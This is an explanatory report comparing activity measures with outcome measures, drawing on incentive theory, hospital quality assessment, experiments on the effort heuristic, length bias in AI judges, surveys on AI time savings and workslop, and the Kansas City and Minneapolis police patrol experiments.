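A manager can compare imperfect measures by two properties that Baker (2002) describes in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. Distortion is the extent to which a measure rewards the wrong mix of work, and risk is the extent to which it varies for reasons the worker can't control. A count of calls is badly distorted but has almost no risk. Counting orders instead reduces the distortion but adds risk, because orders depend more on luck.

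An invented example in the form of Baker's model shows how the two trade off. A salesperson divides effort between calls, a₁, and follow-up with customers, a₂. Follow-up is worth three times as much to the company, and extra effort of either kind gets steadily more tiring:

value to the company = a₁ + 3a₂

cost to the salesperson = ½(a₁² + a₂²)

The surplus is the value minus the cost. It is largest when a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3, which gives a value of 10, a cost of 5 and a surplus of 5. The company can't order these levels because it can't observe follow-up.

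Suppose the company pays b for each unit of calls. The salesperson makes calls until the effort of one more is no longer worth the pay, which happens at a₁ = b, and does no follow-up. The surplus is b − ½b², which is highest when b is 1. It is then 0.5, a tenth of the ideal.

Now suppose that it pays on orders, and that orders depend on effort like this:

orders = a₁ + 2a₂

This measure still undervalues follow-up, which counts for twice as much as calls when it should count for three times as much. If the company pays b per order, the salesperson chooses a₁ = b and a₂ = 2b. The value is 7b and the cost is 2.5b², so the best rate is b = 1.4, which gives a surplus of 4.9, only 2% below the ideal.

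So far orders have depended only on effort. In practice a big customer may go bankrupt, or a competitor's factory may burn down. If pay depends on orders, the salesperson's income will go up and down with such events, and most people need extra pay to accept that. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the cost of this risk is ½rsb², where r is the worker's dislike of risk and s is the variance of the noise. The surplus from paying on orders becomes:

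7b − ½(5 + rs)b²

The best rate is now 7/(5 + rs), which gives a surplus of 49/(2(5 + rs)). As the noise grows, the company should pay less per order, so the salesperson does less of everything. The surplus from paying on calls stays at 0.5, because the company counts calls exactly.

| Risk aversion × noise (rs) | Best pay per order | Surplus, paying on orders | Surplus, paying on calls | Surplus, paying on both |
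|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 4.90 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 44 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 65 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

(The pay per order is for a company that pays on orders alone.)

Once rs exceeds 44, the company does better by basing pay on calls, even though this doesn't reward the follow-up it mainly wants. So an activity measure can be the right choice if results are noisy enough.

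But 44 is a lot of noise. If r is 1, orders have a standard deviation of about 6.6, and they average only 7 under the best contract without noise. The company should prefer to count calls only if luck moves orders by nearly a normal month's sales, which probably isn't the case for most sales teams.

The threshold is high because calls are such a bad measure. If the company could count follow-up instead, and paid only for that, the surplus would be 4.5. Paying for follow-up would then beat paying for orders once rs exceeded about 0.44, a hundredth of the earlier figure. So which activity the company counts matters at least as much as whether it counts activity or results.

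The last column of the table shows the highest surplus possible when the company pays on both calls and orders. This is always higher than the surplus from either measure alone, so the company shouldn't ignore orders completely, however noisy they are. When there is no noise, the best contract pays the salesperson 1.5 for each order and charges them 0.5 for each call, because paying for orders alone would encourage too many calls compared with follow-up. With more noise, the charge becomes a payment. A real company might reasonably decide that such a scheme isn't worth explaining to its staff.

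The example also assumes that the salesperson does nothing without a reward, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do some work on a fixed wage. If the salesperson would happily do 0.2 units of follow-up unprompted, a fifteenth of the ideal, that would be worth 0.6 to the company. A plain salary would then do better than paying on calls, which yields 0.5, and the company wouldn't need to count anything. Even 0.5 is a generous estimate, because it treats every call as genuine, and Goodhart's law suggests that some wouldn't be once calls earned money.

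### Knowing which activity works

Prendergast (2000) argued in *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives* that firms are often more likely to pay for results in uncertain businesses, the opposite of what we would expect if noise discouraged it. The published version, *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), notes that the usual test of that expectation is to look for weaker incentives in riskier settings, and that researchers hadn't had much success in finding them.

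Prendergast argues that a firm in a stable business knows what its workers should be doing, so it can give them tasks and check that they do them. In an uncertain business, the firm doesn't know how workers should spend their time, so it lets them decide and pays them by results to discourage them from abusing that freedom. A company that has sold coffee machines in Leeds for twenty years can tell a new salesperson which offices to visit. If it sends someone to a country where it has never sold anything, it may have to pay commission instead, even though orders there will be much harder to predict.

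This doesn't contradict the arithmetic of the sales example, because uncertainty about results is different from uncertainty about what each activity is worth. The company faced bad luck in its orders, but it knew exactly what calls and follow-up were worth. Without that knowledge, it couldn't have chosen which of them to count. Noisy results are a good reason to measure activity only if somebody already knows which activity produces the results.

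### Judging hospitals by deaths or by treatments

Medicine has the best-developed defence of activity measures, because its results are noisy and doctors often know what works. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) distinguished three things an assessor can look at. Structure is the setting, including the equipment, the staff's qualifications and how the hospital is organised. Process is what doctors and nurses do for the patient, such as ordering tests and giving treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery or death. In this report's terms, structure is mostly input and process is activity.

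Donabedian saw the appeal of judging care by its outcomes, since hardly anyone disputes that survival is good and deaths are easy to count. But patients' outcomes depend on a lot besides their care, and even excellent doctors lose patients whom medicine can't yet save. Some outcomes take decades to appear, a far longer delay than the one that misled Grove. *Composite measures of quality of health care* gives cancer recurrence as an example of an outcome that needs a long follow-up. A hospital also can't learn from a bad death rate alone what it is doing wrong.

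People can also disagree about what a good outcome is. Donabedian cites research on fixing a congenitally dislocated hip in one position. Doctors considered this good medicine for white patients, but it could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time sitting on the floor or in the saddle.

Looking at process avoids some of these problems, since an assessor can ask directly whether doctors practised medicine properly. Donabedian thought the resulting judgments were less stable and less final than those based on outcomes. He called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care, which seems right, because nobody would want a hospital to follow a procedure perfectly if it did patients no good.

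Activity in a hospital is also harder to count than calls in the sales example. Assessors often work from medical records, but a good doctor may keep poor records, and records can be wrong. In one hospital, the pathologist had reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65% of the samples scraped from it. When a researcher named Lembcke had the evidence checked, the true figure was between 5 and 8%. An assessor who trusted the reports would have judged the treatment of an illness that most of the patients diagnosed with it didn't have. Assessors can watch doctors at work instead, but doctors may behave differently when a colleague is watching.

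Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how much the choice between measuring process and measuring outcome matters for heart attacks. They criticised the National Health Service's "efficiency index" for encouraging more activity per pound regardless of whether it did patients any good. But they wanted to measure whether hospitals gave four treatments that large trials had shown to save lives: aspirin, drugs that dissolve clots, and beta blockers and ACE inhibitors, which both reduce the strain on the heart.

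They imagined two hospitals, A and B, that served identical populations and each admitted 450 heart-attack patients a year. Hospital A used none of the four treatments, and 30% of its patients died. By their estimate, a hospital that used all four on every suitable patient would lose about 14%. Hospital B fell between these extremes. They worked out how much data an assessor would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the hospitals, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

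| Death rate at B (30% at A) | Data needed if the assessor compares deaths | Data needed if the assessor compares treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year | Less than 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |
| 25% | 3 years (1,350 patients per hospital) | 27 patients per hospital |
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

In a hospital of this size, the difference between a 30% and a 25% death rate is about 22 lives a year. Detecting it would take three years of data on deaths, but about three weeks of data on treatments. The smallest gap in the table is one life for every 100 patients, which Mant and Hicks considered clinically important because a well-known trial of a beta blocker had found a benefit half as large.

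Measuring treatment is so much more sensitive than measuring deaths because a large difference in care produces a small difference in deaths. Hospital B uses the treatments at 31% of their full potential and hospital A doesn't use them at all, yet this only lowers the death rate from 30% at A to 25% at B. The assessor is therefore looking for a gap of 31 percentage points in treatment, but only 5 points in deaths. The number of patients needed rises roughly with the square of how much smaller the gap is, so a gap about six times smaller needs around forty times as many patients. It doesn't matter much that hospital A starts from zero. If A treated half its patients and B treated 81%, the assessor would still need only about 40 patients per hospital.

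Most of the simplifications make deaths look like a better measure of care than they are. Real hospitals treat different kinds of patients, and an assessor has to adjust for that, usually imperfectly. Mant and Hicks also assumed an unusually high death rate without treatment. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, only 11% of untreated patients had died. From that baseline, full use of the treatments would cut the death rate by about 5 percentage points rather than 16, which would make deaths an even weaker guide to the quality of care.

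The argument depends on the treatments already being known to work. Large randomised trials had counted the deaths of patients who did and didn't receive them, so each hospital could rely on those results instead of repeating the experiment. Without such trials, the assessor would be measuring how faithfully doctors followed a custom. An earlier analysis had suggested that intravenous magnesium might also help heart-attack patients, but the larger trials that followed didn't support this. A hospital that had scored its doctors on how often they gave magnesium would quickly have found differences between them, but couldn't have used those differences to identify who was saving lives.

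Few organisations outside medicine have evidence of this kind. A sales manager who counts calls has seldom run a trial in which randomly chosen salespeople made more calls than the others. The manager may be right that calls lead to orders, but this belief is usually just an impression from past months.

Even in medicine, the list of proven treatments leaves things out. Mant and Hicks mention the skill of the team that responds when a patient's heart stops, and the staff's ability to handle complications. If these make a large difference, death rates become a more useful measure, because they reflect everything the hospital does. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care*, a 2001 review, makes a similar point in favour of outcomes, but agrees that process measures detect differences in quality more easily. Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of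 process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, went further in favour of process measures and wanted them to replace outcomes for judging performance. That seems too strong if it means ignoring death rates, since a hospital with an alarming death rate may have a problem that the process measures don't cover.

American hospitals adopted measures much like the ones Mant and Hicks had recommended. By 2008 almost all of them publicly reported how often they gave suitable heart-attack patients aspirin, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors or a similar drug, partly because the government had tied payments to reporting. *Are AMI Patients with Comorbid Mental Illness More Likely to be Admitted*, a study that used these reports, found 4,483 hospitals in the database but had to leave out 1,547 because they had fewer than 25 suitable patients for each measure. So about a third of the hospitals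 had too few patients to be judged by their treatments, let alone by their death rates.

*What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* reviewed 36 studies of whether hospitals with high death rates, after adjusting for how ill their patients were, give worse care. The results conflicted. One study checked case notes against a list of recommended care and found that hospitals that followed it more closely had lower death rates, but another using the same approach found no such link. Chance may explain some of the conflict, since Mant and Hicks's figures show that it can easily hide a real difference in care when the only evidence is a few years of deaths. But the results would look much the same if the care on the checklist made little difference to patients. Comparing more hospitals in this way can't fully settle which explanation is right, although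 trials had already shown that the four heart-attack drugs work.

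## How people judge effort: laboratory experiments and surveys

Counting activity can be a considered choice, as when a hospital tracks proven treatments because its death rate varies too much by chance. But people also give credit for effort without thinking, sometimes even when they can see the result. Psychologists have tested this by showing people the same piece of work, or two equally good ones, and changing only how much effort it seemed to take.

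### Effort as a guide to quality

The best-known experiments are in *The Effort Heuristic* by Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and colleagues (2004). A heuristic is a rule of thumb, in this case that things which took more work are better. In the first experiment, everyone read the same poem, but some people heard that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others heard 18 hours. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it.

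The second experiment used two abstract paintings by Deborah Kleven. Half the participants heard that one had taken 4 hours and the other 26, and the rest heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer. Those who called themselves art experts relied on the hours about as much as everyone else.

In the third, people rated a piece of medieval armour from either a sharp or a blurry picture, and were told it had taken a blacksmith either 15 or 110 hours. The hours made more difference when the picture was blurry, presumably because people had less else to go on. A manager reading about a project in a field they don't understand often has little else to go on either.

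The participants had reason to consider the hours. A poet who spends 18 hours on a poem has probably revised it, so the hours are evidence of quality for someone who can't tell good poems from bad ones. The experimenters made the hours uninformative by assigning them at random, but the participants couldn't have known that.

The findings have also replicated unevenly. Ziano and colleagues repeated the first two experiments in 2023 and found the same effect for the paintings but not for the poem, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on a different online panel, with mixed results.

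One reason for the inconsistency may be that people hold more than one belief about effort. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, reminded some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. People inferred high quality from long hours only when they had the first idea in mind. Someone who believes that good artists work quickly would see long hours as a bad sign. The order of the questions also mattered, because asking about the artist's talent first made people think of art as a product of talent.

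*The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* found a similar reversal with the everyday creativity of non-professionals. In three experiments, undergraduates rated the creativity of 20 drawings, and they gave lower ratings when told that a drawing had taken a lot of effort.

People also give credit to whoever visibly did the work. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) described products that one person had thought of and another had made, and asked who deserved the ownership and the money. Across seven studies with 1,463 participants, people valued the labourer's contribution above the idea, largely because the labourer seemed to have worked harder. This was true even of legal professionals and of participants who had supplied the idea themselves. Someone who follows Grove's advice to look for leverage, for example by finding a way to remove a third of the steps in a procedure, may therefore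 get less credit than the people who carry out the remaining steps.

### Watching a website work

Companies can use this by showing their work to customers. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built an imitation travel website and asked 266 people to search for the same flight on it. Everyone got the same list of flights and prices, either at once or after 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar. Others also saw the names of the airline sites that the website was supposedly searching, with fares appearing as it "found" them.

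People who saw the search rated the service 5.36 out of 7 on average, against 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. That difference is a little under half a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary between people. The gap appeared at every length of wait, though ratings generally fell as the wait got longer.

In the second experiment, 118 people each tried two sites, one instant and one slow, and said which they would choose. When the slow site showed its work, 62% chose it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%. Showing the work made a clear difference, but it is less certain that most people would rather wait, because each of the four groups had only about 30 people, and 62% of 30 isn't reliably more than half.

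Buell and Norton then tested whether customers were simply learning how much work the site did. Before the search, they told some people that the site would check 100 other sites and showed them the list. These people waited 30 seconds while a progress bar ran, and afterwards guessed, on average, that it had searched 53 sites. People who had watched the search guessed only 28, yet they rated the service higher (5.13 against 4.49) and said that it had tried harder and that they felt more grateful to the company.

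The fourth experiment varied the amount of work. The site searched either 3 other sites or 36, and returned either 15 flights or 433, but the best flight was always the same. Watching the search raised people's ratings. The number of sites made no detectable difference, but with 116 participants the experiment could easily have missed one. Watching added 0.69 points when the site searched 36 others and 0.21 when it searched 3, a difference that could be due to chance.

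The effect reversed when the result was bad. In the last experiment, 280 people used an imitation dating site that gave everyone a match with a compatibility score of 96.4% and varied only the photograph. People shown an unattractive photo rated the site 2.47 if they had watched it search for 15 seconds and 3.24 if they got the match instantly. Buell and Norton compare this to an attentive waiter who brings horrible food. With an attractive photo, watching the search seemed to raise the rating, but the difference could have been due to chance.

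Reassuringly, this means effort doesn't excuse a result people can see is poor. But anyone can judge a photograph in a second. Many results in an organisation are closer to the blurry armour, because nobody can tell straight away whether a new strategy or a reorganised department is any good.

Letting customers watch employees work may improve the service as well as customers' opinion of it. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found in laboratory studies that customers who could watch employees valued the service more, and that employees who could see their customers felt more appreciated and were more willing to make an effort.

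### Effort as a moral quality

In the studies above, people used effort as a clue to the quality of the work. Celniker and colleagues (2023) argued that people also treat it as a clue to character, even when it achieves nothing. In two earlier experiments for a thesis, *The Valorization of Effort*, Celniker had found that people judged a hard-working employee to be more moral than one who worked less hard. The difference remained after allowing for how productive each employee seemed.

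The later paper reported eight studies. The effect appeared in the United States, South Korea and France, and participants also preferred the harder worker as a partner in a task. The sixth study is especially useful here because it describes two factory workers, Justin and Mark, with the same output. Each makes about six widgets an hour, 96% of each man's widgets pass inspection, and both work as fast as they can. The only difference is that Justin finds the job easy and Mark finds it hard.

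Tissot and Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, repeated this study in Germany and Mexico. They registered their plan before collecting the data, and analysed answers from 682 people. Participants rated both workers on 7-point scales for "core goodness", which covers traits such as honesty, and "value commitment", which covers traits such as dedication.

| | Mark, who finds it hard | Justin, who finds it easy | Effect size (d) |
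|---|---|---|---|
| Core goodness | 5.23 | 4.95 | 0.31 |
| Value commitment | 5.72 | 5.48 | 0.23 |
| Warmth | 4.69 | 4.43 | 0.22 |
| Competence | 5.23 | 6.12 | −0.57 |

The effect size, d, is the average gap between a person's two ratings, divided by how much that gap varies between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Celniker and colleagues had found 0.42 for core goodness and 0.76 for value commitment, so the replication supports the effect but suggests it is much smaller. The effect was weaker in Mexico than in Germany. Tissot and Roth had expected older people to admire pointless effort more, but found no sign of this.

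They had also excluded anyone who didn't think Mark was working harder and anyone who failed the attention checks, which helped reduce the sample from 973 to 682. That is a reasonable way to test what people think of effort once they notice it, but the effect would probably be smaller among people reading the description casually.

The largest difference in the table favours Justin. People thought he was clearly more competent than Mark, who struggled, though they thought Mark was slightly more moral. German participants suggested almost the same hourly pay for Mark (€14.02) and Justin (€13.95), and Mexican participants suggested slightly more for Justin. Celniker, who reviewed the replication, called the pay results "interesting and a little perplexing" in the comments published with Fillon's *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?* (2025).

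So a manager with these views might trust Mark more and still promote Justin. The participants seem to have kept their admiration for effort quite separate from their judgement of output. But they knew from the story exactly how many widgets each man made. Few managers know that about their staff, and one who doesn't may rely on a good opinion of somebody's character instead.

The moral judgment may also be sensible, because somebody who sticks at a hard job will probably stick at others, including ones where effort makes a difference. However, Tissot and Roth describe earlier research in which people's admiration levelled off once the effort went beyond what was normal, as when a person who found a wallet went back to the spot three days in a row to look for the owner. The evidence is also narrow, as *See me, judge me, pay me* points out that all the workers in the earlier studies were men.

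### Longer answers from AI

People who compare AI systems are similarly tempted to treat volume as quality. A long answer looks thorough, and checking whether it is better than a short one takes time.

Dubois, Galambosi, Liang and colleagues (2024) measured how the length of an answer affects a model judge's choices in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In the AlpacaEval test, a language model chooses between a system's answers and those of a standard model. They told the standard model to be more concise or more verbose, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. If length made no difference, it should have won about half the time. It won 22.9% of the time when concise and 64.3% when verbose.

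They then estimated from the judge's choices how much it favoured longer answers, and calculated what it would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also brought the test's ranking of models closer to the one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

Chatbot Arena's operators reported in August 2024 that length also affected human votes, more than the other style features they examined, such as headings and lists. They began publishing rankings that adjusted for it.

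Some of this preference for length was justified, because a model told to be brief will sometimes leave out something useful, and a judge should mark it down for that. Correcting for length removes some of that legitimate difference too. The results also don't show that the judges were rewarding effort, since they may just have liked detail. The figures are now out of date, because both the judges and the models have changed many times since 2024. But the experiment with the verbose model is cheap to repeat, and anyone who relies on an automated judge can run it to see how much that judge favours length.

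### The busy managers at Lufthansa

In all these experiments, strangers judged one thing, once, with nothing at stake. A manager sees the same people for years and eventually sees their results. The experiments show that effort can shift a judgment, but not how much it matters in a company, where someone bears the consequences of a mistaken judgment.

*Beware the Busy Manager* (Bruch and Ghoshal, 2002) draws on ten years of studying managers at work in nearly a dozen large companies, including Sony and LG. At Lufthansa, which had almost gone bankrupt in the early 1990s, Bruch and Ghoshal interviewed and observed about 200 managers who had worked on its recovery.

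Bruch and Ghoshal sorted managers by energy, meaning how vigorously they worked, and focus, meaning how well they kept to a goal. Only about 10% were "purposeful", with plenty of both. More than 40% were "distracted", with energy but little focus. About 20% had focus but little energy, and about 30% had little of either.

The distracted managers confuse activity with output. One at Lufthansa was so frantic to cut costs that he dismissed people the company needed, then had to hire them back at higher salaries. Another, a human resources executive, took on three enormous projects within two months. He dropped one, handed another to somebody else and did the third badly.

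Bruch and Ghoshal's stories are convincing, but they give little evidence for their percentages, including the claim that 90% of managers squander their time. They don't explain how they decided who was focused, or whether two observers would have agreed. If they already knew whose projects had succeeded, they may well have judged those managers more purposeful, just as Grove thought better of a manager whose sales were growing. They also report no figures on what each group of managers achieved, and they name no sponsor.

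One of their own cases also shows how hard it is to recognise wasted time. A Lufthansa executive arranged for board members and union leaders to meet for three hours every two weeks. The board members complained that the meetings produced neither savings nor revenue. Over time the two sides came to trust each other, the company avoided a strike, and the unions agreed to unusual wage concessions. An observer at the first few meetings could easily have dismissed them as busywork.

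### Asking people how much time AI saves

Most surveys of AI at work rely on people's own estimates of how much the tools help, but people aren't good judges of their own work. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, 35 people each wrote an advertising slogan, some under conditions that demanded more effort. Those who had worked harder rated their own slogans 4.84 out of 7 on average, while the others rated theirs 3.95. Twenty-four independent judges rated the two sets about the same, at 2.54 and 2.48. The experiment was small and its main result only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that effort can inflate people's opinion of their own output without improving it.

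Among the 8,989 regular AI users in the consulting firm BCG's latest *AI at Work* survey (2026), 42% of frontline white-collar employees reported saving at least eight hours a week, as did 52% of managers and 60% of leaders. The whole survey covered 11,749 workers in 14 markets, according to iAfrica.

If the answers are right, the savings are large. Even if the 42% saved exactly eight hours each and all the other frontline users saved nothing, the average would be 3.4 hours a person, or about 8% of a 40-hour week. A company whose staff used all of that time for equally productive work would get about 9% more done.

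But to know how much time they saved, people have to know how long the work would have taken without AI, and nobody measured that. Their guesses can be badly wrong. In one field experiment, software developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Leaders may report the biggest savings because AI helps them most, or because their work is the hardest to time. The answers also vary widely between countries. iAfrica reports that about 66% of frontline employees in South Africa said they saved a full day, a higher share than in any other country surveyed except India. Some of that gap may come from differences in how people answer surveys.

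These figures also cover only regular users, so they leave out people who tried the tools, found them useless and gave up. You therefore can't estimate a company's total saving by multiplying the average saving by its whole workforce.

BCG is a little careless about the difference between a belief and a measurement. Its press release says that 42% of these users "report saving" a day, which is accurate, but its page for the report says that they "save" it. BCG also ran the survey itself, and it sells advice on reorganising companies around AI, which the report says companies need. That is a reason to want better evidence from somebody else, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

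Even a correct figure for hours saved wouldn't measure output. It measures a reduction in the input needed for a given piece of work, and the effect on output depends on how people use the time saved. BCG found that 66% of frontline users got little or no guidance on this, and that more than half didn't put the time into more strategic work. Strategic work is an activity too, so the company would still have to find out whether it produced anything. The report's lead author seems to accept part of this. In comments on longform.social, he advises companies to look beyond adoption and hours saved, decide how the time should be used, and measure whether people use it that way.

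### Workslop

When one person saves time, someone else may have to do more work. In September 2025, researchers coined the term "workslop" for AI-made work that "masquerades as good work" but does little to advance the task (quoted in MacLellan, 2025). For example, a colleague receives a long, polished report, finds missing context or errors in it, and has to finish the job.

The evidence comes from an online survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers by BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. BetterUp sells coaching and promotes its platform on the same page as the results. UNLEASH (2025) reports that 40% of respondents believed they had received workslop in the past month. They estimated that it made up 15.4% of what colleagues sent them, and 53% admitted that some of what they sent might be workslop too.

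These are beliefs about both quality and origin. Someone who receives a bad report often can't tell whether AI wrote it, and may assume it did because the report is long and bland. Offices produced plenty of bad reports before 2022, so the 15.4% isn't all new.

The cost estimates need even more care. Workers said each instance of workslop took them nearly two hours to deal with. BetterUp put the cost at $186 per employee per month, and at more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. Those figures match only if the $186 applies just to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop, because applying it to all 10,000 would give more than $22 million a year.

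The two hours also include time that people would have spent anyway. AB magazine quotes one of the researchers as saying that dealing with workslop takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI, which is about a sixth of the total. If the cost is in proportion to the time, AI adds about $1.5 million a year for the company of 10,000, and the other $7.5 million or so is the cost of dealing with colleagues' unsatisfactory work in general.

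Even the $1.5 million doesn't subtract any time the sender saved. If AI saves the sender an hour and takes the recipient 20 extra minutes, the company saves 40 minutes overall, although the recipient has good reason to be annoyed. But some senders wouldn't have written the report without AI, and then the whole two hours are extra work. The survey doesn't show how often each case happens.

Workslop seems to damage the sender's reputation more clearly. BetterUp reported that about half of recipients thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 42% thought them less trustworthy. Recipients may be reacting to the poor work or to the sender's apparent lack of effort. A polished report used to be decent evidence that somebody had spent an afternoon on it. Readers who notice that this is no longer true may start to doubt good reports too.

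The same AI-assisted report could appear in BCG's survey as hours saved by the sender and in BetterUp's as hours lost by the recipient.

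## Field experiments that tested activity against results

The people who answered BCG's and BetterUp's surveys had to guess what would have happened without AI. A field experiment uses a comparison group instead of a guess. Researchers randomly choose which places, schools or tasks get more of some activity, leave the rest alone, and measure the results in both groups. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in everything except the activity, so the activity probably caused any clear difference in results.

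Researchers have run field experiments on police patrols, school improvement plans and AI coding tools. In each case, the people doing the work or paying for it were fairly confident that it helped.

### Patrol in Kansas City

In the early 1970s, American cities spent about $2 billion a year on uniformed patrol. The usual justification, given by O. W. Wilson, a former head of the Chicago police, was that people won't commit crimes if the police seem to be everywhere. Hardly any police department had checked whether the activity, hours of patrol, led to the outcome, safe streets.

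In 1971 a group of police officers in Kansas City, Missouri, listed problems that needed more attention, such as burglary and young offenders. Working on these would leave less time for patrol, and some of the group asked whether patrol did any good. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes the trial that followed. The Police Foundation, a private body set up by the Ford Foundation, paid for the evaluation.

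The trial covered 15 police beats with about 148,000 residents. A computer sorted them into five groups of three, matched on crime, calls to the police, ethnic mix, income and how often residents moved. In each group, the first beat lost its routine patrol, so officers entered it only to answer calls. The second kept its usual single car. The third got two to three times the usual patrol, partly from officers withdrawn from the first.

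The trial began in July 1972 and ran into problems within a month. The division was short of officers, some broke the rules, and those assigned to the unpatrolled beats were bored. The police chief suspended the trial, added officers and training, and restarted it in October for a full year. The department checked the crime figures every week and had agreed to stop the trial if crime rose noticeably in an unpatrolled beat, which never happened.

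Police records miss crimes that nobody reports, so the researchers also surveyed about 1,200 households and 110 businesses before and after the trial. They asked people what crimes they had suffered, how afraid they were and what they thought of the police. They then compared the three kinds of beat on each measure.

| What they compared | Comparisons | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
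| Crimes that residents and businesses said they had suffered | 69 | 0 |
| Crimes in police records | 51 | 1 |
| Residents' fear of crime | 60 | 5 |
| Precautions that residents took | 84 | 11 |
| Residents' attitudes to the police | 111 | 16 |
| Police response to calls | 42 | 1 |
| Everything else | 231 | 6 |
| **Total** | **648** | **40** |

Of the 648 comparisons, 40 showed significant differences at the usual 5% threshold, not many more than the 32 or so expected by chance, and they followed no consistent pattern. Precautions and attitudes accounted for 27 of the 40, where chance would produce about 10, so patrol may have had some effect there. But most of these 27 differences appeared in only one of the two samples of households. The questions also overlapped, so one unusual sample could produce several significant results.

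Joseph McNamara, the police chief by the time the report came out, concluded that routine patrol in marked cars "has little value in preventing crime or making citizens feel safe".

The researchers also sent observers out in the cars for 1,230 hours. Officers were free of calls for about 60% of that time, which was when they were supposed to patrol. They spent 23.5% of their free time driving around on police business, such as looking for stolen cars, and 25.5% on things like eating, resting, personal phone calls and driving to relieve boredom. An officer therefore did just over an hour of mobile patrol in an eight-hour shift, which made the number of cars on patrol a poor measure even of activity.

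### Whether the beats really differed

In *Does Patrol Prevent Crime* (1992), the criminologists Sherman and Weisburd objected, rightly, that a trial of 15 beats was too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. In the beats with reduced patrol, for example, street robberies rose by 300% on one measure, but the result wasn't significant because the difference was less than one robbery a month. The 300% figure is less alarming than it sounds, since dozens of comparisons of rare crimes will produce a few huge percentages. The Police Foundation's own director of evaluation had been more careful than the police chief, and wrote only that any effects were too subtle for the trial's measures to detect.

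Another critic, Richard Larson, thought the unpatrolled beats might have had nearly as many police as before, because officers kept driving in to answer calls. Nobody had independently counted the cars. Pate, Kelling and Brown (1975), in *A response to "what happened to patrol operations in Kansas City?"*, replied that patrols had become much less visible in those beats. Risman (1980), in *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment*, also argued that the beats had differed enough for any effect to show up.

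Half a century later, Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime*, avoided this dispute by leaving out the unpatrolled beats. They found the original crime records and compared the beats with extra patrol to those with the usual amount. They also grouped crimes into broad categories, which made a real difference easier to detect. The results pointed to a modest reduction in crime, though they weren't entirely clear.

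In *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime*, Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues (2024) combined 17 studies and estimated that extra patrol reduced crime by 9% on one method and 6% on another, though only the first estimate was statistically significant. Routine patrol therefore probably does prevent some crime, and many police chiefs drew too strong a lesson from Kansas City.

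### Patrol where the crime is

Sherman and Weisburd also objected that Kansas City had spread its patrols too thinly to deter anybody. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses produced more than half of all calls to the police. Yet when observers watched the city's high-crime intersections in the evenings, a patrol car drove past only once every 23 hours on average.

They therefore tested patrol in 110 "hot spots", each a cluster of about 15 addresses. They randomly assigned 55 to get extra patrol for a year from December 1988, aiming for three hours a day, while the other 55 got the normal amount. On the extra patrols, officers came and went unpredictably and often just sat in their cars. This time the researchers checked that the two groups got different amounts of patrol. Over about 6,500 hours of observation, police cars were present 12.8% of the time in the first group and 4.5% in the second.

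In the first six and a half months, extra patrol reduced calls about crime by 13%. Calls about serious crimes such as robbery and burglary fell by only 5%, which could have been chance. The clearest difference was in disorder, such as fights and drug dealing. The observers saw disorder 2% of the time in the hot spots with extra patrol and 4% of the time in the others. The final article, *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (Sherman and Weisburd, 1995), reported a reduction in crime calls of between 6% and 13%.

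Calls to the police rose by half that summer and the department cut back the trial's extra patrols, so by August the two groups were getting almost the same amount of patrol. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, reports that the researchers analysed four different periods and judged the one ending on 31 July the most suitable. Choosing between periods always makes it possible to pick a flattering one, but the researchers had a good reason to leave out months in which the extra patrol hardly existed. The effect also disappeared after July, as it should have if patrol had caused it.

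Calls are also an imperfect measure of crime. A witness may walk over to a parked police car instead of phoning, so calls can fall even if crime doesn't. The observers' counts of disorder avoid this problem, but the observers could see the police cars and may have expected less trouble when the police were there. An early analysis found that disorder was no more common when the police were away than when they were present, which suggests that the effect lasted after they left.

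Sherman and Weisburd estimated that hiring officers for this work would cost about $1,000 for each crime call prevented, or 41 hours of patrol at $25 an hour. This estimate assumes that no crime moved to other streets, which they hadn't yet tested. Many of these calls were about minor offences, so a city could reasonably decide it had better uses for the money.

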